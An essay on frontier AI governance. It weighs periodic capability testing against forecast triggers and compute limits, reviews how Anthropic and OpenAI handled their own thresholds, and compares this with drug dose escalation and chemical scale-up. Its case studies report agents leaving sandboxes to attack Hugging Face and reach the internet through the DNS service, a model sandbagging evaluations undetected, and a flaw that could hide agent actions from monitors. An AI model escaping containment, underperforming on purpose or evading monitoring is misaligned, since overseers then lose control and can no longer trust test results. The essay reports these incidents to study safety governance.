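Anthropic argued in its 2025 policy that AI moves too fast for anyone to know which safeguards will suit models far beyond today's, so a company should measure its models regularly and adjust its safeguards. This approach tests existing models and requires a forecast only for the period until the next test.

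Misjudging how fast an ability is growing causes much smaller errors in short forecasts than in long ones. If a company believes that an ability doubles every seven months when it actually doubles every four, then after three months the ability will be 1.25 times what the company expected, and after two years it will be about six times. A company that tests every three months can correct its estimate eight times in those two years.

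This advantage shrinks when models improve in large steps. If a developer's next model uses 16 times the effective compute of its last, the fourfold rule requires only one test partway through the run, when it has used a quarter of its effective compute. The checkpoint tested then will look weaker than it is, like other mid-run checkpoints. Anthropic's 2025 policy partly addressed this by requiring a follow-up assessment after a model crossed one threshold, to check whether it had also crossed the next.

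Time and staff limit how often a developer can test. Automated tests can run every week, but the trials that come closest to measuring real danger involve people and take months. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six because its teams could not test both often and thoroughly, and automation has only partly removed that trade-off.

Even accurate tests can also come too late. A developer that learns a model is close to a threshold has time to add a safeguard that takes weeks, but not one that takes a year. And if testers fail to bring out an ability, testing more often with the same weak methods will repeat the error. Periodic testing therefore works well for decisions about classifiers, internal access and limited releases, but poorly for security measures that a developer has to begin years ahead.

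### Abaluck's proposal for a forecast trigger

Jason Abaluck's June 2026 proposal addresses late discovery directly. Abaluck argues that the abilities testers have measured may be poor proxies for danger, and may appear only after a model has gained dangerous ones that nobody measured. He would therefore make the forecast probability of a disaster the trigger for regulation. His AI forecasters with inside access, which he calls evaluators, would each independently estimate quantities such as

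P(biological disaster within 12 months | the model is released)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each question would have to be precise enough for a betting market. Abaluck gives the example of OpenAI releasing a future GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. The evaluators would estimate the chance that, by June 2029, an incident to which the model contributed substantially kills at least a million people anywhere in the world.

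The strongest reason to expect inside access to help is that much of what determines a model's abilities is in the developer's plans. Tests of a current checkpoint cannot reveal changes that have not happened yet, and Zhao and colleagues' experiments showed how much a forecaster gains from knowing the training plan.

Abaluck wants evaluators to show that they can forecast accurately before anyone relies on them. They would first have to beat public forecasts on routine questions such as release dates, then predict events more relevant to the risks. For example, Claude Mythos Preview sped up the training of a small neural network about 52 times, compared with 4 times for a skilled human, and evaluators could predict the speed-up that later models would achieve on larger networks. Other questions would cover laboratory troubleshooting and whether a model can persuade people to buy a product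 on a fixed budget. On all of these questions, evaluators with inside information would have to beat superforecasters or prediction markets. Human forecasts would supplement theirs until the evaluators matched superforecasters.

During a pause, people would carry out an extensive audit, and work would resume only once the estimated risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period. This clear restart rule is an advantage over most pause proposals, which leave open how the pause would end. But a pause also cuts off new evidence from training. If the audit and the safety work found nothing reassuring, the estimate might never fall, and the pause would become permanent.

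Companies could hide information to avoid a pause. Abaluck proposes audits of the records and heavy penalties, including loss of permission to train models and criminal charges. He would use evaluators from several sources and keep their identities from the companies, to make it harder for a company's model to collude with them. The evaluators would run in secure facilities without outside network access, and output only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. He doubts that anyone can entirely stop a capable model from hiding code, and suggests that the evaluators allow for this in their estimates. But they would have almost no data for guessing how much they had not seen.

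Calibration is a deeper problem. A forecast of what would happen after a release can never be scored if it stops the release. If the evaluators' highest estimates were all far too high, the regulator would keep pausing development and never find out. It would learn that estimates were too low only through disasters. The preliminary questions help, but skill at forecasting common events is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare ones (see the discussion of accuracy).

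The rule for combining forecasts also matters. Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the highest of the separate risks. Suppose the regulator tracks ten risks, and each estimate has an independent 5% chance of mistakenly rising above the trigger in a given month. At least one would then do so in about 40% of months. Adding risks to the dashboard would produce more false alarms unless the trigger rose with the number of risks.

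At first, the evaluators would be most useful for advice. A regulator could run them alongside the existing tests for a few years and order more testing when an estimate is high. If the estimate is wrong, the extra testing does little harm.

### Limiting computing power or pace directly

Testing and forecasting both make restrictions depend on a measurement of danger. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit in the AI safety community, thinks that nobody can measure danger well enough, and that Anthropic's redesign showed that conditional commitments had failed. He argues that there are no clear capability evaluations to trigger the promised restrictions, and that companies abandon those restrictions when they become expensive. He would rather governments slowed AI now by limiting training compute, taxing chips, banning new data centres or imposing direct legal liability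 for harm.

He would be right in cases like the earlier example of 1,000 models, where delaying every model became better than following the forecast once the forecast missed too many crossings. The case for restrictions that don't depend on measurements gets stronger as the measurements get worse and the harm gets greater.

Karnofsky accepts part of the criticism. He says that he and others overestimated how clearly evaluations would reveal danger, and that in a wide range of cases a company can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. But he thinks direct limits have fared worse politically. He has seen almost no willingness to cap the size of training runs, whereas the test-and-safeguard approach has changed how companies behave, and both California's AI safety law and the EU code contain elements of it. He also thinks that a global pause in 2023 would have prevented almost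 no catastrophic risk and deprived researchers of the chance to study more capable models.

Habryka replies that he wanted gradual restrictions that would have made a later pause easier, not a sudden pause in 2023. He considers the EU's AI Act closer to direct regulation because its duties apply to every frontier developer, even without a dangerous result. The disagreement is partly about how to classify the same laws, so the political record cannot settle it. Habryka's claim that conditional commitments are dead also looks too strong after August 2026, when OpenAI restricted work on Astra under its own framework. But that was one company's voluntary decision, and it doesn't show that others would do the same.

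Better algorithms keep reducing the compute required for a given ability, so a compute cap meant to hold ability constant would have to fall at the same rate. Ho and colleagues' estimates of that rate vary so widely between model families that a regulator could easily set the cap much too high or too low, and would have to test the models trained under it to find out. Taxes and liability do not require anyone to decide how much compute is dangerous, but they slow harmless models along with dangerous ones, and nobody knows by how much.

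## What happened when developers met their own thresholds

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly had to decide whether a model had reached one of their own capability thresholds. They had usually published some kind of warning beforehand, so the dates show how much notice those warnings gave.

### Biological weapons

In 2025 Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, required better protection of weights and stronger barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Anthropic set out its plans for ASL-3 in the 15 October 2024 entry of its public log of the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026). It planned to vet customers who needed looser controls, block dangerous requests and answers with classifiers, analyse suspicious conversations more closely afterwards, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks (tricks that get a model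 to ignore its safeguards). The plans did not include a date by which a model might need these measures.

On 24 February 2025, Anthropic forecast in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that there was a substantial probability its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. It based this forecast on tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave people some help with weapons-related tasks, but not enough for them to succeed.

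The next model, Claude Opus 4, came out 87 days later, on 22 May, with the safeguards in place. Anthropic had been able to rule out that any earlier model crossed the threshold. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without having established that the model crossed it.

This is probably the best example of a company using a forecast as intended under the frameworks. Anthropic tested one model, made a prediction about the next, and finished its preparations in time. But Anthropic put no number on the prediction and judged for itself whether it had come true. Eight days before the release, Anthropic changed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or any insiders working for a state. The safeguards may still have been adequate, but they were ready on time partly because Anthropic had narrowed the threats they had to withstand.

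OpenAI had a similar experience in the same months. On 25 February 2025, it wrote in the system card for its deep research agent that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross that threshold soon. On 18 June it published a fuller warning about upcoming models and described its preparations. A year later, OpenAI said these had included stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and extra security controls. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and called that classification precautionary.

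OpenAI issued the June warning only 29 days before the release, so it may already have had the model in some form by then. The February warning came 142 days before the release and is better evidence of foresight. The AI Digest's respondents had given such a rise in OpenAI's rating only a 30% chance of happening in 2025. OpenAI probably had an advantage because it could see its own test results, but it also controlled the rating.

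### Hacking, from December 2025 to April 2026

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published on 10 December, based its warning on rising scores in capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised for programming, scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected progress to continue and began planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold.

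Two points are very little evidence for a trend, particularly when one comes from a general model and the other from a specialised one. The test also had little room left to measure improvement. On an S-shaped curve, three more months at the same rate would have taken the score to about 96%. The exercises could therefore support a warning about High, but would have been almost useless for predicting when models would reach Critical, the next level.

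The first model that OpenAI treated as High for hacking arrived in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). This was GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, 57 days after the warning. Here too, OpenAI acted without definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. The warning was useful because it led OpenAI to prepare, but nobody can score its accuracy, because a statement that any new model could reach High is compatible both with the next model reaching it and with the next five falling short.

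Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April went further than any of these precautions, but no capability threshold required it, and Anthropic's policy had none for hacking. The company kept the model from the public because of the hacking ability it showed in tests, which no public forecast appears to have predicted. Anthropic's staff had already been using an early version for 42 days when the restricted release began. A company can therefore hold back a model without a forecast or a formal rule, but nothing in Anthropic's policy would have stopped it from releasing this one to the public.

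### A threshold that Anthropic could hardly test

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. But it admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

Anthropic had prepared for this when it launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025, by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, 78 days after launching Opus 4.5. The old policy required a case about the risks of misaligned models only after a model crossed the threshold, so Anthropic did much of the required analysis while maintaining that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold.

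This was a sensible way to avoid arguing about a threshold that nobody could measure well. It worked because writing a report is cheap.

### Astra and the first training pause

The events around OpenAI's Astra model began with an incident involving other models. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, OpenAI discovered on 20 July 2026 that agents it was testing had left their isolated environment and were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, and that nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face.

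In late July OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, including some of Astra's training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) links the pause to the incident. The pause also began before OpenAI reached any conclusion about Astra's hacking ability, so a capability threshold cannot have triggered it.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on the day it discovered the attack, describes another recent gap in the company's tests. During limited internal use, a model trained for long-running tasks failed in ways that the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

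In early August, OpenAI evaluated Astra over a few days. On the night of 6 August it concluded from the results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capability, and announced this the next day. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and encrypted weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

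OpenAI acted within a day of its conclusion, but Astra already existed, and OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against a Critical model during development. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI had therefore done some of Astra's training without protections it now considered necessary. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* asks whether the company caught the problem in time. It did so for the release but was late for development, and nobody can calculate how late because nobody knows when Astra gained the ability.

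On 18 August OpenAI announced that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It had also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools. If the new system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. This gate depends on what a model is doing and needs no forecast, but it leaves staff very little time to respond.

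OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. It reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

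The determination still took judgement, because the definition of Critical refers to many well-defended systems and the expert tests OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. But finding unknown flaws in real, hardened software is much closer to what the threshold describes than scoring well on a benchmark is. OpenAI therefore had better grounds for this declaration than either company had for its earlier ones.

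On the same day, OpenAI declined to say exactly when it would release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI released it two days later, on 3 September, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI added classifiers and monitoring to catch requests that Astra didn't refuse. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, while Astra did so in none.

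OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI saw this only when the model was instructed to do it, and Astra was otherwise more likely to respect restrictions. But if a company cannot detect deliberate underperformance, a low score is weaker evidence that the next model is safe to train or release.

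### The second pause and safety cases

On 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI announced its tighter controls, another agent reached the internet without permission while working on an information-search task. It found that it could send queries to a public chatbot through the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and stopped running its most capable models altogether until it had fixed the gap and tested its defences further, as Kahn reports.

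OpenAI had groups of its own agents attack the strengthened barriers. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, that the company fixed them, and that training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

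A configuration error allowed the September escape, so a better forecast of Astra's hacking ability would not have prevented it. A forecast can help a company decide how strong its isolation must be, but the company then has to build that isolation and check it.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic maintained in August that its own guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. That seems too confident, since Anthropic's Mythos Preview had occasionally got round network restrictions during training. Axios also notes that every major AI company had reported recent cyber incidents.

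On 28 September, three days before it resumed training, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* bases this documentation on the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which are comprehensive, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI treats the full standard as an aspiration because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability.

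*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. The documentation has to cover how the company trains the model to behave well, how it isolates the model, and how it monitors it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must reply. The senior leaders who review the case include the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. A newly discovered flaw that could invalidate the case should trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

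This puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to continue, whereas a capability threshold usually requires someone to find evidence of danger. The individual vetoes also make it harder to outvote one worried executive. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and none of the reported requirements is a forecast of what the model will be able to do by the end of the run. A team that argues its isolation is adequate for the whole run is still predicting how good at hacking the model will become, because isolation that contains today's checkpoint may not contain the finished model.

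OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. BNN Bloomberg's account of the restart mentions the security work but no completed safety case.

### How much notice the companies had

Lead time in the table runs from the earliest dated warning to the date the company announced its decision or released the model. "Doubt" means the company acted because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

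| Case | Earliest dated warning | Basis of the warning | Outcome | Lead time in days | Reason for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons (Claude Opus 4) | 24 February 2025 | Tests of the previous model | ASL-3 safeguards, 22 May 2025 | 87 | Doubt |
| OpenAI, biology (ChatGPT agent) | 25 February 2025, repeated on 18 June | Tests of earlier models | Treated as High, 17 July 2025 | 142, or 29 from June | Doubt |
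| OpenAI, hacking (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 10 December 2025 | Trend in test scores | Treated as High, 5 February 2026 | 57 | Doubt |
| Anthropic, AI research (Claude Opus 4.6) | 24 November 2025 | Tests and judgement | Judged below the threshold, risk report on 10 February 2026 | 78 | Doubt |
| Anthropic, hacking (Mythos Preview) | None known | None | Limited release, 7 April 2026 | None | Test results, with no formal threshold |
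| OpenAI, hacking (Astra) | 7 August 2026 | Tests of Astra itself | Declared Critical on 1 September, released on 3 September | 25 to the declaration, 27 to the release | Doubt, then a positive finding |
| OpenAI, training pauses | None | None | Pauses in late July and September 2026 | None | Incidents |

The companies based their published warnings on tests of the models they had, and extended the results informally to the next one. None of the warnings relied on scaling laws, fine-tuning experiments or time horizons. Only the December 2025 warning cited a numerical trend, and none gave a probability. The companies may have made more careful forecasts in private, but they did not include them in the reasons they gave.

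The longest lead time, 142 days, would be enough to improve misuse classifiers. The 87 days before Opus 4 were about enough, and 57 days were slightly too few unless the work had already begun. No warning came a year ahead, which is how long urgent measures to protect weights may take, and none came close to the time needed for the highest level of security. Anthropic gained more time by starting early than by forecasting well. It published its ASL-3 plans 219 days before it needed them, without having predicted when that would be.

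Even these lead times overstate the warning time for theft and sabotage, which become possible as soon as a dangerous checkpoint exists. Neither company has published the date of its first such checkpoint.

Developers took most of these actions because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and only Astra's Critical rating later became a positive finding. Acting on doubt requires less accuracy than waiting for proof, but it becomes more burdensome over time. As models improve, easy tests rule out less, until every new model needs the stronger safeguards and the tests no longer distinguish between models. Companies have accepted this for classifiers, which are fairly cheap. But protecting against state hackers might require a long pause, and Anthropic changed its rule on that instead.

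### Companies as judges of their own cases

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Outsiders can test a model if the company lets them, but the company decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and when to tell anyone. In September 2026 OpenAI called for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Such approaches would let each company decide less on its own.

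Both companies have at least published unfavorable findings about themselves. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer its policy called for. Anthropic, again the only judge, concluded that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

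The published record also leaves out forecasts that failed. Suppose a company privately expects ten models to reach a threshold, and only four do. If it announces only those four, its warnings will look perfect even though six in ten were false alarms. A company might also fail to notice that a model has crossed a threshold, and then it would announce nothing. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from the cases in the table about how often developers' warnings are wrong. The dated estimates that the EU code requires could reveal some of these errors if developers submit them before they know the result and the AI Office later scores the ones that didn't come true.

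## Lessons from drug dose escalation and chemical scale-up

Drug researchers and chemical engineers often have to take a step whose result they cannot predict well. Animal tests give only a rough idea of how a new drug will affect people, and a reaction that is harmless in a flask may explode in a factory. Both groups limit the size of each step and decide beforehand what would make them stop.

### Raising the dose of a new drug

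Researchers use first-in-human trials to find a dose that is safe enough for larger trials. In cancer research, this is usually the maximum tolerated dose. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* explains that researchers define it as the dose at which a chosen share of patients, usually 20% to 33%, have unacceptable side effects.

Researchers start well below the dose they expect to be the limit. In an example from *Adaptive design methods in clinical trials*, the starting dose is a tenth of the lethal dose. The second dose is double the first, the third is 67% higher than the second, and each later dose is 33% higher than the one before. The percentage increases get smaller as the dose approaches the range where serious harm is likely. Researchers may also use sentinel dosing, in which they give the drug to one volunteer and observe the reaction before giving it to the others.

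The most common way to decide whether to raise the dose is the 3+3 rule. Researchers give three patients the same dose and go higher if none of them suffers serious toxicity. If one does, they give three more patients the same dose and go higher only if all three are well. Otherwise they stop, and take the dose below as the maximum. If a dose seriously harms a share p of patients, the chance that researchers will go higher is

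(1 − p)^3 + 3p(1 − p)^5

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients suffers serious toxicity. The second is the chance that exactly one of them does and none of the next three do.

| Patients who suffer serious toxicity at this dose | Chance of going higher |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

Even at a dose that seriously harms 30% of patients, researchers would raise the dose about half the time, because three patients are too few to reveal the risk reliably. If the true rate were 63%, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the three was seriously harmed.

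Suppose five successive doses seriously harm 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 45% of patients. About 31% of trials would reach the fifth dose, and about 37% would stop before the fourth. Small steps limit how far a trial overshoots, but they don't prevent overshooting with so few patients at each step.

O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method as an alternative in 1990. Researchers begin with a curve that relates dose to the risk of serious toxicity, and treat at least one constant in it as uncertain. After each patient or small group, they update the curve using the results from every dose tried so far. The next patients get the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target.

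In a simplified example, the target risk of serious toxicity is 30%, and researchers consider two curves equally likely. On the mild curve, the third dose causes serious toxicity in 10% of patients and the fourth in 20%. On the harsh curve, the third causes it in 40% and the fourth in 60%. If three patients take the third dose without serious toxicity, the probability of the mild curve rises to 77% and the estimated risk of the fourth dose falls from 40% to 29%, so the researchers move up to it. If one of the three has serious toxicity, the estimated risk of the fourth dose rises to 46%, and they stay at the third.

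*Adaptive design methods in clinical trials* compares the two approaches in simulations. When the true maximum was 150 milligrams per square metre of body surface, the 3+3 rule gave an average estimate of 125 and used 19.4 patients, while continual reassessment gave 141 and used 15.5. This advantage can disappear when there are few doses. Hinsley, in *Selected Abstracts from the 2019 NCRI Cancer Conference*, simulated trials with three doses. The 3+3 rule found the right dose 46% of the time on average, and continual reassessment found it 36% to 49% of the time, depending on the starting assumptions and the number of patients in each group.

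*Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* (Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues, 2012) found that 49% of 84 first-in-human cancer trials had used the 3+3 rule and only 7% a modified form of continual reassessment. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* (Jaki, Clive and Weir, 2013) suggests that the 3+3 rule may have survived only because it is easy to explain. According to *TrialDesignBench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), recent changes in standards, most notably the US drug regulator's Project Optimus, have made many earlier designs obsolete. Project Optimus encourages companies to look for the best dose instead of the highest one patients can tolerate.

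### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London received TGN1412, an experimental antibody for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The dose was 500 times lower than one that had caused no observed harm in monkeys, according to the review *Beyond Body Weight*. All six soon suffered a cytokine storm, a life-threatening release of the molecules immune cells use as signals. *Living in LALA land* reports that some were permanently injured. Staff had given the infusions about ten minutes apart, so all six men had received the drug before anyone knew how the first would react.

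The monkeys were a poor guide because the antibody activates CD28, a receptor whose distribution on certain immune cells differs between monkeys and people. The review *TGN1412* notes, however, that the monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, which should have prompted more caution.

The European Medicines Agency then revised its guideline for high-risk biological drugs. Developers must base the first dose on the lowest dose they expect to have any effect in people, test the drug on human tissue, and use sentinel dosing.

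The 500-fold safety margin gave no protection in the disaster because researchers had measured it in an animal that reacted differently from humans. A large safety buffer for AI could fail in the same way if it is measured on a benchmark that misses what makes a model dangerous. The revised guideline starts from the first sign of any effect. An AI developer could similarly take precautions once a model can complete any part of a dangerous task, even if it succeeds only once in thousands of attempts.

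### Why large reactors overheat

Many chemical reactions release heat, and heat speeds them up. An engineer has to remove the heat as fast as the reaction produces it, which is harder in a large vessel. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a leaflet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that heat production grows with volume, while cooling depends on surface area. A reactor ten times larger in every dimension produces 1,000 times as much heat but has only 100 times as much cooling surface, so each square metre of wall must carry away ten times as much heat.

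The rate of cooling follows the formula

heat removed = U × A × (T − T_c)

Here A is the area of the cooling surface, T is the temperature of the mixture, T_c is the temperature of the coolant, and U describes how easily heat passes through the wall. If the mixture in the small reactor had to be 5°C warmer than the coolant, the mixture in the large one would have to be 50°C warmer.

Suppose the large reactor then gets 20°C too hot. By a common rule of thumb, reactions double in speed with every 10°C rise, so this one would produce four times as much heat, while the cooling would increase by only 40%. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, attributes thermal runaway to heat production rising exponentially with temperature while heat removal rises only linearly.

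Chemists can find the dangerous temperature in advance by calorimetry. They heat a small sample in a cell that loses very little heat, to imitate a large reactor, and record how fast the temperature and pressure rise. A strong outer vessel protects them if the cell bursts. Chemists then use a pilot plant, larger than laboratory equipment but smaller than the factory, to test how well the cooling and mixing work.

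EPA's *How to Prevent Runaway Reactions* (1999) advises companies to find the limits of each process by experiment. It also recommends adding a key ingredient gradually when making the resins it discusses. In 1997 an operator at a Georgia-Pacific factory in Ohio put all the ingredients into an 8,000-gallon reactor at once and then heated them. The reactor exploded and killed the operator.

### The T2 Laboratories explosion

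T2 Laboratories, a small company in Florida, made a petrol additive. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) reports that one of T2's owners, a chemist, made about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor that sometimes needed heating but never cooling. T2 then built a production plant with a 2,450-gallon reactor, about 9,300 times as large.

The first full-size batch, in January 2004, overheated unexpectedly. Two of the next nine also overheated, one of them uncontrollably. T2 changed the recipe for each of these ten batches, so it could not isolate the cause. After the eleventh batch, it told investors that the start-up had succeeded. A consultant had advised a formal hazard study, but the Board found no sign that T2 did one. In 2005 T2 increased its batch size by a third, again without any recorded analysis.

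On 19 December 2007, the cooling apparently failed during the 175th batch. The reactor exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds (640 kilograms) of TNT, killing four employees and injuring 32 people, 28 of whom worked at other businesses nearby.

The Board later tested the recipe in a calorimeter. The intended reaction occurred at about 350°F (177°C). Above 390°F (199°C), a second, far more violent reaction began between the sodium and the solvent, and it burst the test cell. The owner's laboratory tests had never gone above 380°F. The Board's test cell held 116 millilitres, about 1/80,000 of the reactor's volume, so T2 could have found the limit cheaply and safely.

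T2 made 133 batches at the larger size before the one that exploded. Because the cooling worked in those batches, they gave little information about what would happen if it failed. Similarly, a training run that stays inside its isolated environment does not show what the model could do if the isolation failed.

Testing at an intermediate size also helps little if a company then changes the process. The Board describes how MFG Chemical, a Georgia company, made three batches in a 30-gallon reactor and then used a different recipe in a 4,000-gallon one. In 2004 its first full-size batch released a toxic cloud that sent 154 people to hospital.

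### Scaling AI training in bounded steps

An AI developer could likewise scale up training by a limited factor, test the model, and continue only if the results met conditions set beforehand. *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) proposes a version of this for developers with better algorithms or data. They would first train a model with much less compute than the leading models used, then pause to test it. If it already beat the leading models, they could stop. Tests would become more frequent as a run approached the level of the leading models, and a sudden jump in ability would stop the run automatically.

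The general idea has had some support among experts. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, using a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Support averaged 1.2 for gradual scaling, but only 0.6 for not releasing models much more capable than any existing ones. Sixteen percent of respondents disagreed with the second proposal, the largest share for any of the 50 statements. The researchers didn't ask for reasons.

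The right step size depends partly on how much compute goes to the smaller models trained along the way. If a developer trains a separate model at each step, and each uses k times as much compute as the last, the smaller models together use up to 1/(k − 1) times the compute of the final one. Twofold steps would nearly double the total, fourfold steps would add about a third, and tenfold steps about 11%. Continuing one run from a checkpoint takes less compute, but tests of a mid-run checkpoint understate its capability.

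*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests much larger steps for a proposed partnership between the US, its allies and companies. The partnership would start with a pilot project and then decide separately on each new supercomputer and frontier training run, roughly every one to two years. At recent growth rates, training compute would increase 5 to 25 times between decisions. That interval is reasonable for controlling spending but too long for catching a dangerous ability early.

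Drug researchers raise doses in large steps at first and smaller ones near the limit, which takes fewer steps than using small ones throughout. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project argues that limiting companies to a fixed share of their compute for research would add most of the extra time while models were still relatively weak, although time is more valuable later, when the risks are greater. A developer could follow the drug researchers' example by increasing compute tenfold at each step while its models are far from a capability threshold and only twofold once they pass the alert threshold.

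Stopping rules carry over well to AI. T2 kept production going after each surprise and tried to correct the problem along the way. To avoid this, an AI developer could write down before each step which test results would rule out the next one. It could also stop whenever a result fell outside its forecast range, even if the model seemed harmless, because a surprise shows that its forecasts are unreliable. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies may need a contingency plan for a training run that produces a more capable model than they expected. In drug trials, independent boards monitor safety, which makes it harder for a company to ignore its own stopping rule. Schons points out in *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* that AI development has no standard equivalent.

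A developer can also update its forecast after each step, as in continual reassessment, by refitting its scaling curves to all the results so far. Hinsley's simulations suggest that this is less useful with only a few steps, because the forecast then depends heavily on the developer's starting assumptions. Keeping the training recipe the same also helps. If a developer changes the data, algorithm and compute together, it can't tell which change caused a surprising result. Schons notes that a company that modifies a drug must do comprehensive new studies. By the same reasoning, a developer that substantially changes its recipe should go back to a smaller scale.

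In calorimetry, chemists test a small sample without the heat loss that normally keeps it safe. AI researchers can similarly fine-tune a small model or give it hints to bring out abilities early. But chemists know from physics why heat loss matters and how it changes with size, while AI researchers have no comparable theory of how fine-tuning or hints reproduce the effects of scale.

### Where the comparison fails

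Dose-finding methods assume that a higher dose is at least as toxic as a lower one, and researchers can measure the dose exactly. Training compute is a much less reliable guide to what a model can do. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that many ideas for governing AI will need to change if developers increase the compute used to run models instead of to pretrain them. Limits on one activity can also shift compute to another. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that when OpenAI restricted itself in July 2026, its compute "moved rather than stopped".

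Each new patient in a trial also provides fairly independent evidence, whereas repeated tests of AI models can share the same flaw. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability 80% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would miss the ability in both a dangerous model and its successor only 4% of the time. But if the testers lacked a tool that the ability requires, the same gap could affect both tests, and the chance of missing it twice could be close to 20%.

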